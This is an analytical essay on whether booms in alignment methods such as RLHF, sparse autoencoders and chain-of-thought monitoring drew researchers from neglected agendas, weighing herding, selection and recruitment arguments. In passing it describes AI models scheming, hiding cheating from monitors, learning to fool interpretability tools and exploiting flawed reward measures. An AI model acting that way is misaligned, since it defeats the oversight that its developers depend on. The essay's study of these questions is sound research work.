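# Neglected alignment agendas during method booms and the counterfactual cost of herding

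## Method booms and the agendas said to be neglected

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Much of its technical work is called alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how to do this, so they pursue many agendas. An agenda is a line of research with its own aim and methods that several people follow over years. The most detailed survey of the field for 2025 is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorted the public technical work of the twelve months to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas, some with hundreds of people working on them and one with three. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly captured "things you can write a paper on already", so the survey probably over-represents fashionable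 work.

A method boom is a period in which many researchers take up one alignment method within a short time. Herding is choosing a research topic because others have chosen it, rather than because of one's own assessment. A boom doesn't prove herding, since many researchers can independently judge the same new method to be the best use of their time. Critics nonetheless hold that booms have drawn researchers away from less fashionable agendas, at a counterfactual cost to the field, meaning the value lost compared with a stated alternative.

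### The main booms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) set off the oldest and largest boom. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second predicts people will prefer.

Earlier researchers had tried learning from human ratings on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for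 which it is hard to write a reward by hand, with about an hour of one person's time.

The boom in language models came almost five years later. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models, trained with people in the loop, were now the default on its API. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that human evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called RLHF the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release, with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples, but noted that little public work had systematically set out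 its flaws.

It is unclear how many of the people in this boom were ever candidates for other safety work. Arb Research put the wider family of such methods at more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time) "in some sense", and most of them work on the teams that prepare companies' models for release. Many would presumably be doing product engineering regardless of what alignment researchers found interesting.

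Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a step of a calculation, then alter those parts and check whether the output changes as predicted. They have pursued this work under that name since around 2020. A sharper boom within the field began in late 2023 and centred on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single units inside a language model are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small network that learns to split the model's internal activity into separate features that people can name, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hoped to find the features associated with deception, for example, and monitor them.

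Arb Research listed 44 outputs on SAEs and related methods for the year to November 2025, more than for any other interpretability agenda, and described the funders as "everyone, roughly". Enthusiasm for SAEs had fallen by then. The critiques in the same entry include a post titled *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made SAEs a lower priority.

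Two recent booms, in chain-of-thought monitoring and emergent misalignment, went faster. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers, looking for signs of cheating or deception. This works only as long as the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer, and training pressure can break that link. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad task, such as writing code with security holes, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. It is a finding rather than a method, but it belongs with the booms because researchers took up the recipe for producing and studying it much as they take up a method. Arb Research listed 17 outputs for each of the two in a single year, and wrote that emergent misalignment was a new agenda which "quickly led to a stream of exciting work".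 Work on it was continuing in the middle of 2026, when *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the misbehaviour is so uneven from one test question to the next.

### Four agendas that critics call neglected

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. RLHF needs such methods because its reward model learns from human judgements, including the mistaken ones. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They class this as a problem that no improvement to RLHF can fully solve.

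Debate is one proposed remedy. It rests on the bet that, in the limit, it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. In a typical experiment, a judge answers questions about a long text without seeing it, while two copies of a model that can see the text argue for opposite answers over several rounds. The experimenters then compare the judge's accuracy with that of judges who heard no debate or only one adviser. The debate work that Arb Research lists for 2025 includes *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues.

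Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and alignment are. One of its problems concerns agents that modify themselves or build their own successors. Take an agent that acts only on what it can prove in some formal system T, and that wants to build a successor which also reasons in T. Before it approves the successor, the agent wants a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. In symbols, it wants T to prove, for every statement P,

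(T proves P) → P.

Löb's theorem, a standard result in logic, prevents an agent that reasons in a consistent system T from trusting every proof by a successor that also reasons in T. The theorem implies that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it already proves P, so T cannot give this assurance for any other statement, including false ones. The agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the one before. Researchers look for conditions under which an agent can approve a successor of its own kind without this weakening. They call such agents "tiling" because each generation repeats the pattern of the last. Arb Research guessed that between one and ten people work on the problem, and listed four outputs for the year, including James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*.

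Evaluation science is the study of whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to measure. It is separate from building more tests, which already has plenty of people working on it. Arb Research found so many evaluations that it gave them their own top-level division, but it put "Science of Evals" in its "Graveyard", the section for agendas it knows to be inactive.

One example of the work comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal while pretending to comply. Its researchers had built tests for scheming and simpler tests for its precursors. Marius Hobbhahn reported in a research note that the precursor tests had "limited predictive power" for the scheming tests. Whether either kind of test predicts what a model does in ordinary use is a separate, harder question. The note also shows that the Graveyard label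 is a little too strong, because some evaluation science continues under other headings. Arb Research filed the note under capability evaluations.

Technical governance work is technical research that rules and agreements depend on, such as verification, auditing methods and compute monitoring. Suppose several governments agree that no company may train a model with more than a set amount of computation. An inspector cannot determine that amount from the finished model, but the agreement could require developers to save copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training and record the data and settings used in between. The inspector would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check that each one arrives at the next saved copy. This would confirm a declared training run, but to find undeclared runs the inspector would need a separate account of where the chips are and how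 they have been used. Arb Research excluded nearly all work of this kind from its survey as out of scope, so a low count there is not evidence that the agenda is small.

Not everyone who complains of neglect would list the same agendas. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), perhaps the bluntest statement of the complaint, uses a newcomer who works on debate as its example of someone working on an easy problem.

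### What "neglected" can mean

People who call an agenda neglected may mean that few people work on it, or that few people work on it relative to its importance. They may also be referring to its marginal value, meaning how much one more researcher would add. Marginal value depends on headcount and importance, but also on tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of work can be expected to bring. Only marginal value bears directly on what is lost when researchers herd into a fashionable method. Strictly speaking, an agenda is neglected when one more researcher would add more to it than to that method.

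Anyone would call tiling agents research neglected by headcount, but whether it is neglected relative to its importance depends on what one expects of AI. Someone who thinks future systems will redesign themselves will find ten people far too few, while someone who thinks alignment should be studied through experiments on actual models may find ten plenty.

Even if the problem is important, if progress needs years of mathematical preparation, a recent computer science graduate who programs well but has never studied logic will add close to nothing to tiling in the first year. The same graduate might add something real to RLHF, even with 500 people already working on it. Tiling is therefore not neglected in the marginal sense for this graduate, though it may well be for a trained logician. Wentworth, who wants far more effort on the hardest problems, thinks that making any progress on them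 takes roughly the skill of a "physics postdoc".

A crowded area can also have important work left to do. Well over a hundred people build and run tests of what models can do, yet one researcher who showed that a widely used test predicts nothing could change how all the others interpret their results.

### Compared with what?

Any claim that a boom caused a loss depends on what would have happened without it. Researchers who joined the boom count as displaced if they would otherwise have worked on another safety agenda, and as additional entrants if they would not have worked on AI safety at all.

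Suppose that twenty people start work on SAEs in one year. Without the boom, six of them would have worked on debate or evaluation science, and the other fourteen would have taken ordinary software jobs. The boom therefore took six people from other agendas and added fourteen to the field. Its counterfactual cost is what the six would have achieved elsewhere minus what all twenty achieved on SAEs.

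A critic may instead compare with a world in which all twenty joined the field and spread out over the agendas where they were most needed. The loss then looks much larger, but the critic has to explain how the fourteen would have come into AI safety without a method they could pick up quickly. Much of the disagreement about herding comes from people using different comparisons without saying so.

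The speed of a boom probably also affects the mix. When a method takes off within months, the people best placed to join are already in the field, which should raise the share of displaced researchers. Fellowships that put newcomers on projects of a few months work against this, but the newcomers need supervisors, who could have spent that time on something else.

Wentworth argues that most of the field has succumbed to the streetlight effect, working where progress is easy to see rather than where the answer is likely to lie, and that this has left the hard problems without people working on them. Others reply that most of those who came in with a boom would never have joined AI safety without an accessible method, so the booms took few people from the neglected agendas. Defenders of the popular methods hold that effort went where it could achieve most, and one reader who reviewed Wentworth's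 post called much of what he complains about "correct prioritization by tractability".

The argument about newcomers depends on what share of the entrants were displaced researchers. The argument from tractability could hold even if all of them were, because it concerns whether the work they moved to was worth more than the work they left.

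## The case that booms drew researchers away from other agendas

Critics who say that booms drew researchers away from agendas that would have made better use of them need to explain why those researchers would choose a fashionable method or stay with it. Wentworth gives the most developed explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He assumes that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, links to arguments for that view made elsewhere, and asks how the field could have ended up there.

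### Visible results keep people in place

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a training programme or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the evidence people can see is misleading. The usual example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching see nothing wrong, although the AI's internal state may register the theft. If they train the AI to give answers that look right to them, it will learn to say that the diamond is still there.

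After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on. His funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, while his work's effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. Across a whole field, this process leaves most people working on problems that yield results easily. Wentworth concedes that those might happen to be the right problems, since the process would favour them whether or not they were.

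The effect compounds quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 60% of those still on the hard problem leave it, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After three years, about three people remain on the hard problem and 26 on the easy one, even though nobody was biased at the start.

However, the story explains who stays in an agenda, but we learn little from it about popular methods pulling people out of other agendas. Alice moves to technical governance and Bob stays on debate, and other critics consider both agendas neglected. Someone who wants more work on scalable oversight should be pleased that Bob stayed.

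The harm also depends on how well visible results track value. If bad ideas fail within weeks, funders are right to drop people who have no results. The argument is much stronger for work that could be valuable and still show nothing for years. One reviewer of Wentworth's post passed on an objection from Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. This would mean that the selection effect exists but is not unusually bad in alignment. Another reader thought funders could correct the effect, but was told that they may be unable to tell which research is aimed at the hard problems.

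### Companies choose among theories

Wentworth treats the AI companies as a special case of selection. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's view, read generously, might permit racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The names plainly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who led the early work on RLHF.

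In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls that researchers had three proposals for scalable oversight around 2018. Christiano's iterated amplification would combine many copies of a model that imitates a person to handle tasks the person couldn't. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train models to help them judge the work of other models. All three men then worked on RLHF, which they justified as a first step towards these schemes. Ngo concludes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." He knows of only two more principled attempts at scalable oversight inside OpenAI, and neither went far.

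Ngo's clearest example of a project that absorbed safety researchers is WebGPT, a model that OpenAI taught to browse the internet and that became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and this persuaded several alignment-motivated researchers to join the project. They are probably the closest the debate comes to identifying displaced researchers, but Ngo doesn't say what they would have worked on otherwise. One of their colleagues on the reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo that he had told everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was obviously bad. He instead studied how models exploit flawed measures of success, so people on the same team with much the same incentives could evidently choose differently.

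Ngo describes a subtler effect on agent foundations. Christiano's "prosaic" alignment meant aligning systems that developers build without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. He presented it as an alternative to understanding intelligence more deeply, and Ngo thinks that both Christiano and MIRI treated such understanding as useful mainly for building a new kind of AI from scratch. That left no obvious place for someone who wanted to use agent foundations to align ordinary neural networks, the use Ngo now finds most exciting. If he is right, this framing kept some potential newcomers from ever considering agent foundations, and a count of people who switched agendas would not include them.

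The history supports parts of Wentworth's parable. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed scaling up language models inside OpenAI, while outsiders took his reputation as evidence that the company's strategy was sound. But the alternative was less attractive than the parable suggests. By Ngo's account, MIRI used its pessimism about prosaic systems to justify trying to build AGI itself, so without the RLHF boom some of the effort might have gone into building AGI rather than into patient theory. Ngo's account warrants some caution because he writes largely from memory about colleagues. After publication, he withdrew a criticism of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, when readers produced contrary evidence. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team was among those who disagreed with Ngo, so some work called scalable oversight clearly continues. Ngo expects most of it to produce better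 training data for current models without extending to much more capable ones.

The best first-hand testimony for selection comes from Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. In a reply to *What just happened?*, he wrote that in early 2023 his group saw that language models lacked a space to write out their thinking, and that software built around the models could make them much better at acting on their own. The group judged that publishing this would speed up AI capabilities, so it kept quiet and continued its work on the theory of agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, whereas it would probably have grown if it had pursued the idea. Funders and colleagues, he argued, give almost no credit for steps not taken. He has since reported that the group's funding rose in 2026, but he doesn't think this weakens the argument.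 This is one case, told by someone with an interest in it, but it shows a group at the disadvantage that Wentworth's model predicts.

### Whether researchers flinch

Wentworth thinks selection can't be the whole explanation, because newcomers drift towards easy problems even before anyone funds or drops them. In his example, Carol also starts on ELK. She notices that tampering with the sensors can make a failure undetectable, which removes the feedback researchers normally learn from, and she wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. Wentworth says she is then thinking about the core of ELK for the first time, but she sees no starting point and within seconds turns back to something easier.

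She comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may call the easier version useful marginal progress, or say that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful. If someone argues her out of one reason, she finds another. The only experiment he mentions is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He has heard that participants very reliably added a false assumption and declared the level impossible without it. That shows how people handle puzzles under odd constraints, so it is weak evidence about how researchers choose an agenda.

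Some readers rejected the account outright, including one reviewer of the post who called it "armchair psychologizing" about opponents' supposed cognitive deficits. The account is hard to test because Wentworth classes a researcher's defence of an easier problem as a rationalization and asks anyone who wants to argue the merits to do so elsewhere.

One sceptic asked whether flinching happens at all. He pointed out that the field socially rewards people who present important new difficulties, such as sensor tampering. He agreed that researchers sometimes choose problems because they are tractable, but doubted that they do so by looking away. If they did, he argued, Wentworth should be able to convince them that their agendas were doomed by walking them through the objections, and he was fairly sure that Wentworth couldn't. He thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing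 work that looked good in terms of the main problem.

A defender of the model answered that five years earlier people had admitted almost openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would therefore work on something vaguely related. Another reader, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, thought that the vast majority were doing comfortable work and only a few were "staring into the void". These impressions come from different social circles. The sceptic limited his claim to people around him, naming Redwood Research, METR and ARC as organisations whose work he rated highly, and allowed that academia or the training programmes might be very different.

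Both sides could be right about rewards. Under the selection model, someone who names a new difficulty in a post should get credit, because the post is itself a visible result. Someone who then spends two years failing to overcome that difficulty should get none. Settling whether researchers get credit for naming problems therefore wouldn't settle whether they get credit for working on them.

Wentworth's reply moved some way from the original model. In his conversations, researchers usually accept the flaws he points out but still believe their research is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. A person can believe this even after facing the hard problem directly. His defender went further and half agreed with that belief, saying that alignment researchers working where progress is easy would eventually solve the real problems, but that it would take far too long.

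### How careful people can herd

Economists showed in 1992 that herding can arise without the skewed rewards that selection relies on or the psychological failure that flinching relies on. Abhijit Banerjee presented one model in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch presented another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow the people who went before, whatever that person's own judgement.

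Take two agendas, A and B, one of which is better, with nothing to favour either at the outset. Researchers choose one after another. Each has a private judgement that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not what they privately thought. Dana goes first and follows her judgement. Eli goes second. If his judgement agrees with Dana's choice he follows it, and if it disagrees the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. The chances after these two choices are:

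- both choose the better agenda: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- both choose the worse agenda: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- they choose differently: 0.24

Now suppose that both chose A and that Farah, who is next, privately favours B. If A is better, she had a 0.48 chance of seeing two choices of A and a 0.4 chance of judging wrongly. If B is better, the chances were 0.28 and 0.6. The probability that A is better is therefore

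(0.48 × 0.4) / (0.48 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.6) ≈ 0.53.

Farah should choose A against her own judgement. Observers learn nothing from her choice, because they know she would have chosen A whatever her own judgement was, so the next researcher is in the same position. The hundredth researcher has no better evidence than Farah had, although 99 people now appear to endorse A.

When Dana and Eli choose differently, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. A cascade eventually forms, and the chance that it settles on the worse agenda is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%, however many people follow. One person choosing alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so the crowd does barely better. If 101 researchers had instead voted according to their private judgements, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

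In Banerjee's starker example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the people have private evidence that B is better. The one person with evidence for A happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out her own evidence, so she follows general opinion and chooses A, and everyone else ends up there too.

Some of these assumptions suit alignment research. Newcomers can see which projects others choose much more easily than the doubts behind those choices. Companies also keep doubts private. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that the team monitored all external communications and might refuse or edit anything that risked controversy. But much of the field argues in public to an unusual degree. Wentworth published his private judgement in his post,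 and the model doesn't account for people who do that.

The model also assumes that everyone chooses once, and that the better agenda is better for all of them by the same amount, however many have already joined. In reality, researchers can switch after a few months, as Alice did. They also differ in skill, and an agenda usually offers less to each new arrival as it fills up, which gives them a reason to leave a crowd. But a popular method comes with shared software, supervisors and jobs, so joining the crowd may be the best choice even for someone who knows that the crowd's original choice was bad.

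People who reason carefully about their own contribution can also end up crowding an agenda. Fifty researchers might each judge correctly that one more person on SAEs would add more than one more person on debate. If all fifty act on that judgement at once, the last to arrive may well add less than they would have elsewhere. Ngo compares such reasoning to investing in a bubble and planning to sell before it bursts, since in both cases other people are making the same decision. He recommends choosing as if on behalf of many people.

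Public results are the main weakness of the assumption. In the example, a cascade rests on little more evidence than one person's judgement, however many people join it. If someone publishes a result against A that is only as reliable as a private judgement, the next researcher who privately favours B should choose B, and people's choices become informative again. Something like this may have happened with SAEs, where disappointing results lowered enthusiasm within about two years. Alignment researchers can often show that a method fails at its task, but they find it much harder to show that the task matters for systems nobody has built. A shared mistake about importance could therefore last much longer than one about technique.

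### Interpretability and the avenues beside it

Interpretability drew this complaint before the SAE boom. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, reviewed the ways interpretability might reduce the risks from advanced AI and found almost all of them unconvincing. He thought too many junior researchers' projects were on interpretability. He recommended they work on preventive measures against deception, systems designed so that people can follow their reasoning, and above all ways to help companies and governments coordinate. "There is a level of coordination above which we don't die," he wrote, and he saw no such threshold for interpretability.

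He also argued that researchers outside the large companies could do interpretability, because it needs little computing power or prestige. Google DeepMind had plenty of prestige, and he thought the company should have used it for papers that would help with coordination. On this view, a boom does the most harm when it draws in the few people whose position lets them do work that others can't.

Segerie worried that interpretability can also help developers build more capable systems, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to fool it. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that the same worries apply to any technique for building aligned models. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance work, and had criticized interpretability in particular because it was a manageable target. His case is therefore much better evidence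 for a misallocation between technical alignment and governance than for one between interpretability and debate. The interpretability boom drew people away from governance only if they would otherwise have worked on it, and he had no figure for how many would have.

Ngo, who later criticised most of the field, disagreed with Segerie in 2023. He called interpretability clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works. He accepted that researchers were probably giving it too much weight and that other avenues were neglected, but complained that Segerie had listed the alternatives without arguing for them.

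Another participant thought that alignment researchers paid too little attention to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how extremely wide networks learn, which academic theorists had developed. Researchers could analyse which functions a language model's version of the kernel can learn, and so perhaps predict which tasks the model will manage, but nobody had done so. Others replied with the example of a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves. The kernel theory can't explain this, because it treats what each unit responds to as fixed from the start of training. Researchers might therefore have had a good reason to pass over the approach, given its known limits. But studying the kernel could also have shown where the theory fails, as its advocate suggested,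 and this would have taken little enough work for a few people to try.

### Progress that uses up time

In 2025 Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made an argument that, unlike those so far, doesn't assume anyone would otherwise have worked on another agenda. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy a system before they are solved.

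Suppose a company will deploy a powerful system once it solves a legible problem, which would take four years, and that an illegible problem needs three years of thought. Without a boom, researchers solve the illegible problem a year before deployment. If a boom brings enough people to the legible problem to solve it in two years, the company deploys a year before the illegible one is solved. This loss occurs even if everyone in the boom would not otherwise have worked on alignment, and it would be worse if the boom also drew researchers away from the illegible problem. Dai thought that researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems as leaders do, so illegible problems are also more neglected. He concluded that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

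One reply to *What just happened?* added that companies have their own reasons to solve legible problems, so safety researchers who solve them early mostly bring forward work that would have happened anyway. Another argued that companies can't profit from a model they can't align, and that aligning the current model is always one of the main bottlenecks to deploying it and starting on the next. The history of RLHF gives this some support. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said of his company's early work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

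Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is a counterexample. By Ngo's account, it had no RLHF training and produced fairly unhinged outputs, yet Microsoft released it. If companies will deploy a system despite a visible problem, solving that problem early shortens the time left for other work by less than Dai's argument implies, and may prevent some harm in the meantime. The argument also depends on someone using the extra time. Its supporters accept that most work on illegible problems will fail, but answer that once a crisis draws everyone's attention to these problems, it will at least help to know which approaches are dead ends.

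## The case that accessible methods brought in new people

One argument for method booms is that a fashionable method that is easy to learn should enlarge AI safety instead of dividing up its existing researchers, because people join fields they can get into. A beginner can learn some methods within weeks, using free tutorials and small models that anyone can download, and can have a result to show soon afterwards. Most of the case against booms assumes that the people who joined them would otherwise have worked on another safety agenda.

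Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that beginners can learn the method quickly, and the people who run training programmes argue that AI safety can use many more entrants than it has. Even if both claims are right, the other agendas may still have lost a lot.

### Learning interpretability in weeks

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own". It has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power, and its experiments produce results quickly. He assumes that readers know basic Python and some machine learning, and gives them at most a month to learn the basics, which include writing a small language model from scratch and learning to apply a few core techniques to GPT-2 Small, a modest model from 2019. One of these techniques is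 the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity.

One of his exercises shows how little a beginner needs. The student has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through the small model, and records the internal activity at a middle layer. Averaging each set and subtracting gives a direction:

v = (mean activity on happy prompts) − (mean activity on sad prompts)

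The student then adds v to the model's activity while it writes and has another model rate how happy the results sound. If the ratings rise, v captures something about happiness that the model uses. The student soon knows whether the idea worked, without training anything.

After the basics, Nanda recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then longer projects in sprints of a week or two. He says complete newcomers he supervises at MATS, a fellowship that pairs entrants with experienced researchers for about three months, can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But those newcomers have passed a demanding selection, in which he takes about 32 candidates for a five-week trial and keeps only some of them, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

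The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week course in London with one week on interpretability, gives a better idea of what a less select group can learn. According to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), the 26 people who finished that summer rated their interpretability skills at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and about 6.3 afterwards. These are self-ratings, and ARENA has an interest in showing improvement. On average, participants thought they would have needed almost ten weeks to learn the whole course alone. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen", so many people may still need a course to learn a method they could learn alone.

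Nanda and others made interpretability accessible on purpose. Nanda was producing resources to help build the field when AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed him. He and Smith wrote a guide to the prerequisites because they thought people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". If that effort helped draw newcomers to interpretability, the same effort spent on another agenda might have drawn some of them there instead. ARENA has already done something similar for evaluations, which it teaches people to build in a week. The same participants rated their skills at 3.7 before the course and 7.3 after it, a bigger gain than in interpretability.

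### Whether easy entry enlarged the field

Safety research did attract new people. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that safety research had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia "is not hurting for students."

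Some newcomers seem to have chosen interpretability because it was accessible. One participant in a 2024 debate about interpretability had spoken to a fair number of people joining the field to work on it, and reported that they found it easier to understand than other alignment work, with cleaner projects, and that it would seem less strange to an academic who had never thought much about alignment. Another participant thought it is so hard to make progress on most other directions that could help with very advanced AI that working on them is miserable. Some people who took up interpretability might have left the field if those had been the only options.

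Growth alone isn't enough to conclude that the method caused it, though, because interest in AI rose everywhere in the same years. ARENA received about 370 applications for its January 2026 course and 571 for its course that summer, when enthusiasm for SAEs had already faded. The course also covers reinforcement learning and evaluations, so the SAE boom probably didn't cause most of the increase.

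ARENA's participants were also too familiar with AI safety to support the argument well. The organisers advertise mainly to people who already know something about AI safety, and their first selection criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety instead of general AI development. Eight of the 26 participants were already doing AI safety work or on a safety fellowship, so the course can't have brought them into the field. The argument is stronger for people with no earlier interest in safety who came across Nanda's videos while studying machine learning, but a training programme's figures include them only if they later apply.

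The people who run these programmes make a broader case for letting more people in. MATS wrote in its announcement of the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* that people "from a wide range of backgrounds and career stages" can contribute. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, recalls someone telling him in his first month that entrants have to work out "what tier of god-tier" they are. He hopes the field can take in a much wider range of people, and doesn't think its researchers need a PhD. In *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the organisers of a 14-week part-time course argue that full-time fellowships overseas shut out skilled engineers who can't leave their jobs or families. These arguments don't favour interpretability in particular, because a part-time course in evaluation science would meet the same need.

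### Who could have done the hardest theory

Wentworth himself gives one of the better arguments that booms have done little harm to agent foundations. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he blames much of the drift towards easy problems on recruitment. He thinks most newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs mainly attract "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools", and he doubts these students have the skill to see a way into the core problems. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, few of the people who took up SAEs could have contributed to agent foundations.

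Wentworth's answer is to recruit other people. He says that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see places to start immediately, and he has in mind people like those who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He would like them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the people around them would value progress on the core problems. The loss would then be the work physicists would have done if recruiters had gone after them instead, rather than the work SAE researchers would otherwise have done. Estimating it would require knowing how many physicists would have come, and whether the money and effort spent training interpretability newcomers could have attracted them. Wentworth relies on his impressions of people he has met.

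One reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. The programme's own figures partly support this. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 88% of that summer's 60 scholars had at least a bachelor's degree, so few were undergraduates fresh from a student club. But only 13% had a PhD, and 10% were working towards one. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS put the usual share of postdocs at about 10% and said it would like more. Wentworth was probably wrong about where the scholars came from, yet most of them still fell short of the level he thinks necessary. Degrees are a rough guide to that level, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself and doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people the same general skill as one in physics.

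Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants in summer 2026 held or were pursuing doctorates, and the group's fields included particle physics and neuroscience, whereas earlier courses drew more on mid-career software engineers. The advertisement for Nanda's MATS stream went to DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. Accessible programmes are therefore reaching roughly the kind of people Wentworth wants, so his recruiting claim gives defenders of booms less support. A mathematician who chooses interpretability could be a real loss to agent foundations.

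The recruiting claim also applies only to the hardest theory. Someone who can measure whether a direction inside a model affects its tone has most of the skills needed to check whether one test of a model predicts the results of another. The newcomers could have entered evaluation science, and many could have run debate experiments, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they went to interpretability.

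### Mentors, places and money

People who would not have entered the field without the boom can still displace people who would have worked on other agendas. Suppose a programme has one place left and two applicants. One is a software engineer who read about SAEs and would never have applied otherwise, and the other wants to work on evaluation science. If the engineer gets the place and the other applicant goes back to an ordinary job, evaluation science has lost a researcher because of the boom. Anyone who asked only what the people in the boom would otherwise have done would miss this loss, because the displaced applicant was never part of the boom.

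ARENA accepted about one applicant in 16 to 19. The range reflects its report, which gives the number of offers as 30 in one part and 35 in another. Applications had risen by more than half since the previous course, but 27 people started, compared with 29 participants before. The extra demand made it harder to get in but did not increase the number of trainees.

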